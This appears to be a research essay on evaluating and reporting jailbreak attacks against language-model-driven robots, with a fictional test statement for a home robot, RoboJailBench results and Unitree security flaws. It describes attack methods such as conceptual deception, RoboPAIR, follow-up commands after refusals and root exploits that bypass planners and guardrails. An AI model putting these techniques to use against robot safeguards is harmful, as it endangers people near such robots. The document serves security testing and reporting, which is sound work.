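ASR@B counts every target query equally, but a refused query can be worse for the attacker than an accepted one, partly because a refusal may contain little information. He and colleagues tested AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that chooses its next strategy from the target's previous response. Within 100 queries, it succeeded on 92 percent of requests to Llama-3.1-8B but only 16 percent of requests to gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that gpt-oss words its refusals so uniformly that they give the attack little information for choosing its next strategy.

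Their other results fit this explanation. Best-of-N, which makes random changes without using the responses, lost only 25 percentage points between the two models, compared with 76 for AutoDAN-Turbo. But the attacks differ in other ways too, and nobody varied the wording of the refusals alone, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The other reason is that refusals can attract attention. A company may suspend an account after repeated harmful requests, and a robot's owner may hear it refuse. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure has a probability $d$ of ending the attacker's access. The chance of success within $B$ tries is then

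$$p\,\frac{1-r^B}{1-r}, \qquad r=(1-p)(1-d)$$

where $r$ is the probability that a try fails and the attacker can continue. If $p$ is 0.1 and failures have no consequences, ten tries succeed 65 percent of the time. If each failure has a 5 percent chance of ending the attack, that falls to 55 percent, and with a 20 percent chance it falls to 34 percent. In the last case, even an unlimited query budget would only raise the chance of success to 36 percent.

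These values of $d$ are invented. A laboratory test can't measure how often a real owner would intervene, but it can record the number of refusals and whether the robot responded to them by locking the account or sending an alert. Readers can then make their own assumption about $d$.

Attackers can reduce refusals by doing more work before each query. ReNeLLM checks whether a rewritten request still looks harmful before sending it to the target. ReCode, which He and colleagues designed, rewrites the request once and then makes changes without an attacker model. It succeeded on 85 percent of requests to GPT-5 within 20 target queries and used an average of 7.19 attacker-model calls per request.

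A report should include the number of attacker-model calls. Token counts are worth adding if the calls vary in length, as they did in the attacks on RoboGuard. For most attackers, these calls are a smaller concern than the risk of discovery.

On a robot that nobody monitors, a refusal may delay the attacker by only a few seconds. It can also be part of the attack, as in the two-message attack on the Go2. A report should therefore count refusals separately, without assuming that each one is equivalent to a fixed number of ordinary queries.

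### A statement for an invented home robot

The statement below describes a test of the Tolly 2, a fictional home robot with wheels and one arm. An offline search produced five prompts for each of 40 harmful tasks. For each task, the tester spoke the five prompts in order of their offline scores and went through the list up to four times, stopping at the first success.

An item is essential if the success rate could mean something different without it. The tester may withhold details that would make the attack easier to repeat, such as the wording of a prompt or the questions that revealed the system prompt. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, doesn't disclose the details of its high-risk evaluation tasks. But the counts, including the failures, should still be public because they don't help anyone carry out the attack.

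Withholding the prompts makes it harder for outsiders to check the result. The smartcard scheme partly solves this problem. Under ENISA's rules, the laboratory explains its scores, the developer can challenge them, and a certification body settles any disagreement. A robot tester can similarly give the full record to the manufacturer and an independent laboratory, and publish everything except the prompts.

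| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Product and date | Tolly 2, software 4.1.7; planner version as stated by the robot, unconfirmed; 9 to 20 November 2026 | Essential |
| Tasks and success | 40 tasks in five categories of physical harm and privacy violation; the robot had to perform the action, and two people checked each recording | Essential; exact tasks may be withheld |
| Access at the start | Spoken commands from any person; no weights, system prompt, function list, map or guardrail rules | Essential |
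| Access acquired | System prompt, function list and model name, through 35 spoken probing queries | Essential; the questions may be withheld |
| Feedback and presence | Spoken reply and movement only; tester within two metres; no objects moved during an attempt | Essential |
| Offline search | 600 surrogate queries, 15 per task; 1,900 attacker-model and judge calls | Essential; the surrogate's name may be withheld until a fix is available |
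| Spoken budget | 20 target queries per task; conversation history cleared between tasks | Essential |
| Result | 4, 12 and 22 of 40 tasks within 1, 5 and 20 spoken queries: 10%, 30% and 55% (95% intervals 3–24%, 17–47% and 38–71%) | Essential |
| Plain requests | 1, 2 and 3 of 40 tasks within the same budgets | Essential |
| Failed queries | 476 of 498 spoken queries: 391 refused, 52 misheard or cut off, 33 accepted without a harmful action | Essential |
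| Interrupted runs | 3 tasks restarted after a lost connection; earlier queries counted towards the 20 | Essential |
| Discovery effort | 18 working hours and 3 hours of machine time before the spoken test; 12.5 hours of spoken attempts, including resets | Essential |
| Reuse effort | A colleague spoke each of the 22 successful prompts five times: 83 of 110 attempts worked, or about two minutes per success | Essential |
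| Skill | One person with two years of chatbot testing and no robotics experience | Essential; name may be withheld |
| Equipment and cost | Laptop, €45 in model fees and one robot at €2,900 | Essential |
| Defences active | Planner's own refusals, manufacturer's guardrail and obstacle avoidance; no lockout or owner alert after refusals | Essential; details of an unfixed flaw may be withheld |
| Attack potential | Time 1, expertise 3, knowledge 0, window 1, equipment 0; total 5, Basic (2022 edition) | Optional |
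| Prompts and recordings | Held by the manufacturer and an independent laboratory | May be withheld |

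## Comparing studies and applying a result to a deployed robot

A full statement like the one for the Tolly 2 lets readers work out what the result means for people other than the tester. Some of these people will have less access or time than the tester, and many will be interested in a different robot.

### What a result implies for another attacker

Suppose an attack jailbreaks a robot on 60 percent of tasks within ten target queries. Anyone with at least the same access and at least ten queries could do as well on that robot and those tasks by running the same attack. A failure on a task shows only that this attack didn't work within ten queries. Another attack might have worked, or the same one might have worked with more queries.

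To write this as a rule, let $R(a,B)$ be the highest success rate that anyone with access $a$ could reach within $B$ target queries. If a test measures a rate of $r$ with that access and budget, then, apart from sampling error,

$$R(a',B') \ge r \quad \text{whenever } a' \supseteq a \text{ and } B' \ge B$$

The measured rate is a floor for every attacker who is at least as well equipped. It isn't a ceiling for anyone.

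Here $a$ is the access the attack used, which may be less than the tester had. A success rate measured with ten queries doesn't give a lower bound for an attacker limited to two, unless the report also includes the rate at two queries.

The rule applies only when the extra access comes without conditions. A logged-in operator can usually do more than a bystander, but the robot may record the operator's name and commands. If the operator can't log out, they can't repeat the bystander's anonymous attack, so neither has strictly more access than the other. Similarly, someone using the phone app in another building and a visitor who can move objects in front of the camera each have access the other lacks. In such cases, one person's successful attack carries over to the other only if it used nothing the other lacks.

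*Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports a demonstration at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference in which a Unitree Go2 attacked a person after people had simply talked to it. This one success suggests that anyone with the demonstrators' access to a Go2 running the same software could do the same, but it can't show how often they would succeed.

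The rule gives no lower bound for a different robot. A tester can use a study of another system to choose which attacks to try, but still has to try them.

### RoboJailBench and the 100 percent results of 2024

*RoboJailBench*, published in May 2026, removes some of the usual obstacles to comparison by running four attacks on the same model with the same images. Yeke and colleagues tested RoboPAIR and BadRobot's three fixed attacks on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. They took 100 images from each of five existing collections of robot or driving data and generated another 90 to cover 18 categories of harm. Each image is paired with one harmful and one harmless request about the scene.

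The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model accepted. Conceptual deception is the BadRobot attack that rewords a harmful request as ordinary movements.

| Dataset | Plain request | Conceptual deception | RoboPAIR | RoboPAIR against RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID (robot arms) | 3 | 37 | 17 | 15 |
| RoboVQA (long tasks) | 25 | 96 | 78 | 53 |
| RH20T (robot arms) | 35 | 99 | 69 | 46 |
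| Robo2VLM (robot arms) | 1 | 29 | 25 | 24 |
| PhysicalAI-AV (driving) | 1 | 98 | 70 | 46 |
| RJB-Instructions (generated images) | 4 | 94 | 81 | 31 |

Without a defence, conceptual deception beat RoboPAIR on every dataset. Across all datasets and defences, it averaged 74 percent and RoboPAIR 49 percent. An attacker who can run RoboPAIR already has a language model that could do the rewording, so by the rule above, the floor for that attacker is the higher one, from conceptual deception. On DROID, for example, the floor is 37 percent, although RoboPAIR reached only 17 percent.

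That ranking may not hold for other models. When Zhang and colleagues tested BadRobot's three attacks on five planners in 2024, conceptual deception ranked first on only one. On Gemini, conceptual deception was far ahead of the other two attacks. The safety misalignment attack, which gets a planner to refuse in words but act anyway, did no better than a plain request on five of the six datasets. An answer of "okay" or "deny" can't combine a verbal refusal with action, so the test format may have disabled the attack.

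Yeke and colleagues don't state a query budget, but they used each attack's default settings. RoboPAIR's default is ten rounds, so its searches probably sent at most ten queries to the target per task. Conceptual deception needs only one target query after another model has done the rewording. The paper doesn't report the round in which each search stopped, and each image contributes one outcome per attack and defence, so readers can't tell how the rates would change with fewer queries or repeated tries.

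Gemini may well be harder to jailbreak than the older planners, but the fall from RoboPAIR's 100 percent in 2024 doesn't show this on its own, because the tests differ in at least three ways besides the model.

The Jackal's planner received updates as the robot moved, whereas Gemini saw a single image. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to a changing scene, which their test doesn't allow.

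Yeke and colleagues also changed the form of the answer, telling the model to answer "deny" if a request was malicious and "okay" if it was benign. This reminder to look for malice, which an ordinary planner doesn't receive, probably lowered the success rate. But the model didn't have to produce a plan that worked, which made success easier. The net effect could have been to raise or lower the success rate.

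The tasks also differed, and they clearly matter. With the same attack and model, changing only the dataset moved RoboPAIR's rate by 64 percentage points, while its best result is only 19 points below 100 percent. Measuring how much the models have improved would require running one of the 2024 planners on the new images, or Gemini on the old tasks with the old test of success.

### Why RoboGuard did so much worse

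RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 92.3 to 2.3 percent in its designers' simulations. In RoboJailBench, it cut the overall attack success rate only from 56 to 36 percent. It blocked none of the 444 conceptual deception prompts that the undefended model had accepted.

The scoring can't explain this, because it could only favour RoboGuard. Yeke and colleagues counted an attack as successful against RoboGuard only if it had also succeeded without a guardrail.

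Their explanation is that details can be lost when a request is translated into a plan. RoboGuard checks the planned function calls, not the wording of the request, and Yeke and colleagues found that words such as "boiling" or "violently" sometimes disappeared from the calls. If a request to smash a bottle against a counter becomes one call to pick it up and another to put it down, the plan contains nothing for RoboGuard to flag.

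But a robot that carried out those two calls would just put the bottle down. Some of the attacks counted as successes against RoboGuard may therefore have produced harmless plans. We can't tell how many without running the plans, at least in simulation.

The results by category partly fit the explanation. On the generated images, RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's successes from 13 to 1 of 15 requests for illegal activities such as theft and trespassing, where harm depends largely on which object or place is involved. For physical safety, where harm often depends on how forcefully the robot moves, successes fell from 25 to 11 of 30. These numbers are small, and RoboGuard blocked no conceptual deception in either category.

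The two teams also gave RoboGuard different information. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, a real Jackal updated its map as it moved. In one test, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that stopped the robot from hitting them. Yeke and colleagues had a vision-language model write each map from a single image. They also added functions for picking up and placing objects, removed a function for asking the user to clarify, and patched errors in the constraints that would have crashed the program.

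Both sets of results can be accurate, since the robots and inputs were so different. The designers' figures are more relevant to a buyer of a wheeled robot with a reliable map. RoboJailBench is more relevant to a robot arm that works from camera images, although its counts need the caveat about harmless plans. Neither set of results replaces testing the guardrail as the manufacturer has installed it.

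### Matching a study to a product

Before applying a published rate to a product, compare the two on four points.

1. **Model version.** Plain harmful requests from RH20T got past Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in 35 percent of cases but past Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 6 percent. Yeke and colleagues ran their attacks on Gemini alone, so the attack rates are weak evidence about a robot that uses another model. If the manufacturer won't name the planner, treat this point as unmatched. A robot's own answer about its model is only a clue.
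2. **System prompt.** Park and colleagues tried 15 role prompts that ordinary users had shared online, such as instructions to act as a tutor or an engineer. One fixed attack on a Llama 2 chatbot had succeeded on 14 percent of requests with the default setting. With the role prompts, its success rate ranged from 4 to 64 percent. Most commercial robots probably have a role prompt of some kind, so a test of the bare model could be wrong in either direction.
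3. **Defences.** List every defence in the study and in the product, and check which attacks it stopped. Yeke and colleagues also tested a defence from Google that reminds the model that the situation is real. On RoboVQA, it reduced the success of attacks based on fiction or role-play from 47 to 29 percent, but conceptual deception rose from 96 to 100 percent.
4. **Input channel and language.** A rate for typed prompts doesn't include the errors that speech recognition introduces. Language can matter as much. On the Go2, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, found that the robot's conversational system rejected inappropriate prompts in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese with insults and unsafe dialogue. They give no success rates, and the example concerns speech, not movement. It is still a good reason not to apply results from RoboJailBench, which is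 entirely in English, to users who speak another language.

If any of these points doesn't match, a tester can run a sample of the study's tasks on the product. Even ten tasks can reveal a large difference. If an attack with a published success rate of 74 percent fails on all ten, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate on the product extends up to 31 percent. The tester can then rule out the published rate for that attack on the product, but another attack might still work.

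### What an attacker can learn by buying one

The next step is to work out what a buyer could learn by taking the robot apart at home. A study may call a robot black-box because its users can only talk to it, but a buyer also has the hardware, the phone app and plenty of time.

Two security researchers pooled their money to buy a Go2 and spent seven days examining it. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws they found, each of which gave them root privileges. They could trigger both from the robot's handheld controller, and the access survived a restart.

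Huang, Li and colleagues found ten weaknesses in the same model. Every Go2 used the same built-in encryption key, so an attacker could extract it once and use it against other units. The researchers could also copy the robot's entire software over USB and write altered software back.

A flaw like this changes several entries in the access profile. An attacker with root privileges can issue movement commands directly, without jailbreaking the planner. They may also be able to read any system prompt, function list or guardrail rules stored on the robot, and switch off defences that run there. But they don't necessarily get the planner's weights. The Go2 that Robey's team tested sent its queries to a model on OpenAI's servers, so even full control of the robot would not have given an attacker white-box access to its planner.

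An attacker who buys a robot learns only part of how it works. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), researchers examining a Unitree G1 identified all 22 of its software services and recovered the key to one layer of encryption. After more than 500 attempts, they still could not work out how a second layer, tied to the individual robot's hardware, generated its key.

Some flaws give deep access to people who haven't bought the robot. In September 2025, two researchers published a Bluetooth flaw that gave anyone within range root privileges on Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum, they had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. *CVE-2025-35027*, the flaw's entry in the public register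 of software vulnerabilities, links it to firmware version 1.1.8 on the two robot dogs and 1.4.4 on the humanoids, according to the copy kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

A jailbreak study can be correct about a robot's planner and still mislead a buyer about the danger from a passer-by. Even if the planner refused every request, someone nearby might be able to bypass it, so a report should list the robot's known security flaws next to the jailbreak rate.

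Most of this evidence concerns Unitree. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who runs a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. The number of published flaws is therefore a poor guide to how Unitree compares with companies whose robots few outsiders have examined. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) finds that security differs greatly between makers of robot dogs, so a tester has to check each product separately.

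### Rate limits, logs and account bans

A robot's commands may pass through a phone app, the manufacturer's servers and the company that runs the language model. Any of these could limit the number of commands, keep a log or block an account. The tester should find out which do, and whether anyone reviews the logs. An unread log doesn't stop an attack, but it may help identify the attacker afterwards.

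A daily rate limit mainly affects someone who has the robot for only a day and wants to run a long search on it. If a manufacturer allows 100 commands a day, a visitor who gives two commands won't notice the limit, and an owner can still send 3,000 in a month.

Model companies sometimes intervene. In January 2025, OpenAI took action against a developer known as STS 3D, who had used its Realtime API, a service for voice applications, to build a motorised rifle mount that aimed and fired in response to spoken commands. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, a company spokesperson said that OpenAI had identified the violation itself and told the developer to stop before Tangermann contacted the company. OpenAI's policies prohibit weapons work and some kinds of automation that could put people at risk.

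Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* confirms the main facts and adds that the device went viral after a video appeared on Reddit. OpenAI didn't say in its statement whether it noticed the developer's queries or the video. The case is therefore good evidence that a model company will act against a user who attracts public attention, but weak evidence that its monitoring would catch one who doesn't. The case also wasn't clearly a jailbreak, because the developer designed the whole system to fire on command.

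OpenAI could also easily act against the developer because he had built the device on its service. With a commercial robot, the account may belong to the manufacturer, and blocking it could disable every robot of that model. If a passer-by misuses someone else's robot, banning the robot's account punishes the owner. A company also can't block an attacker who rehearses on an open model at home.

A tester can check part of this by recording whether the harmful requests led to any action, such as an account ban, by the robot, the app or the surrogate's provider. If nothing happened after several hundred refusals, the report shouldn't count account bans as a defence. Testers who told the companies about their work in advance should mention it, because the companies may have exempted their accounts.

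### Setting an expiry date

A result can go out of date even if the robot itself doesn't change. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes a case in which the manufacturer changed only its servers. Laflamme had found that anyone with a valid Unitree account could recover another robot's secret key, because the company's cloud service didn't check who owned the robot. The key enabled a Bluetooth attack that gave root access. In July 2026, Unitree added the ownership check, so an attacker now needs an account bound to the target robot or must already have the key. This changes the account entry in the access profile but not the robot's firmware number.

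Such changes can accumulate quickly, as they did for the Go2. Researchers published the Bluetooth flaw in September 2025, the ten weaknesses in December, and Laflamme's two in February 2026. A report written in September 2025 with a six-month expiry date would have needed revision twice before it expired. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10, in firmware versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. OffSeq knew of no attacks using it at the time.

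The report should expire when the manufacturer changes the planner, system prompt, firmware or account rules, or when someone publishes a relevant flaw or a working prompt. A fixed expiry date is a useful backup, because manufacturers can change a planner on their servers without announcing it. Six months is reasonable for a robot that receives frequent updates, though no study has established the best interval.

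Results showing that attacks failed also need retesting when a better attack appears, because a new method can succeed where the old ones failed even if the robot hasn't changed. A successful attack remains a valid result until something about the robot changes, and a tester can quickly check whether it still works. On the Tolly 2, repeating all 22 successful prompts five times each would take less than three hours. If they stop working, the manufacturer may have fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked those wordings, so the tester should also try some new ones.

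### Three people and the Tolly 2

Three people might misuse the invented Tolly 2: a passer-by with time for two commands, a renter who has the robot for an afternoon, and an owner who has it for months. The table shows which figure from the test report is most useful in each case, before and after someone publishes the 22 prompts that worked.

| Person | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
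| Passer-by, two commands | Plain requests: 1 of 40 tasks with one command, 2 of 40 within five | Reuse: 83 of 110 attempts worked |
| Renter, one afternoon | Plain requests: 3 of 40 tasks within 20 commands | Reuse: about two minutes per success |
| Owner, several months | Prepared attack: 22 of 40 tasks within 20 commands | The same 22 tasks, without the discovery effort |

An unprepared passer-by is closer to the plain-request figures, which suggest a success rate of 2.5 to 5 percent for two commands. The headline results of 10, 30 and 55 percent don't apply, because the tester spent 18 hours preparing those prompts. But the plain-request figures are only a floor. With 40 tasks, even the figure for one command is compatible with a true rate of up to 13 percent. A passer-by could also improvise a more effective prompt. On the Go2, following a refused request with a plainer command worked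 in 34 of 35 trials. The Tolly's tester didn't try this, and a report meant to cover passers-by should include it.

The renter is the hardest to assess. The spoken test took about 90 seconds per command, including resets, so a four-hour afternoon allows around 160 commands. That is eight times the largest budget in the test, but the renter doesn't have the tester's prepared prompts, so the renter's success rate could be above or below the tester's 55 percent. It is at least 7.5 percent, the rate for plain requests within 20 commands, and could be much higher. To narrow the range, someone would have to spend an afternoon improvising with the robot and record when each task first succeeded.

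Renters who plan ahead may come closer to what an owner can do. If the Tolly's system prompt is already public, they can run the offline search at home before collecting the robot. If the Tolly had a flaw like the Go2's, an afternoon could also be long enough for a renter to install altered software that affects the next customer, so the rental company should check the software after each rental.

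The rule of inference applies directly to the owner, who can get everything the tester had. If the software hasn't changed, the owner could therefore expect to succeed on at least 55 percent of the tasks (95 percent interval, 38 to 71 percent). The other 18 tasks aren't safe from the owner, because the tester had only five prompts for each and tried each prompt at most four times. An owner with months could write hundreds more prompts, or look for a software flaw and bypass the planner.

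Publishing the successful prompts helps the passer-by most. When a colleague repeated those prompts, 75 percent of the attempts worked. A passer-by with two commands would have a 75 percent chance of success on one of those 22 tasks if each prompt either always or never works, and a 94 percent chance if all the prompts are equally reliable. The passer-by might do somewhat worse in a noisy street than the colleague did in the test room, but would still do far better than with a plain request. The renter could get through all 22 tasks in about 45 minutes.

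The owner gains much less from the published prompts, which only save the roughly 30 working hours that the tester spent finding and trying them. Those 30 hours also give the manufacturer a rough idea of how soon after release someone could publish a first set of prompts. If the manufacturer then blocks only the published wordings, the passer-by can again only make plain requests or improvise, but any owner willing to spend another 30 hours may be able to publish a new set.
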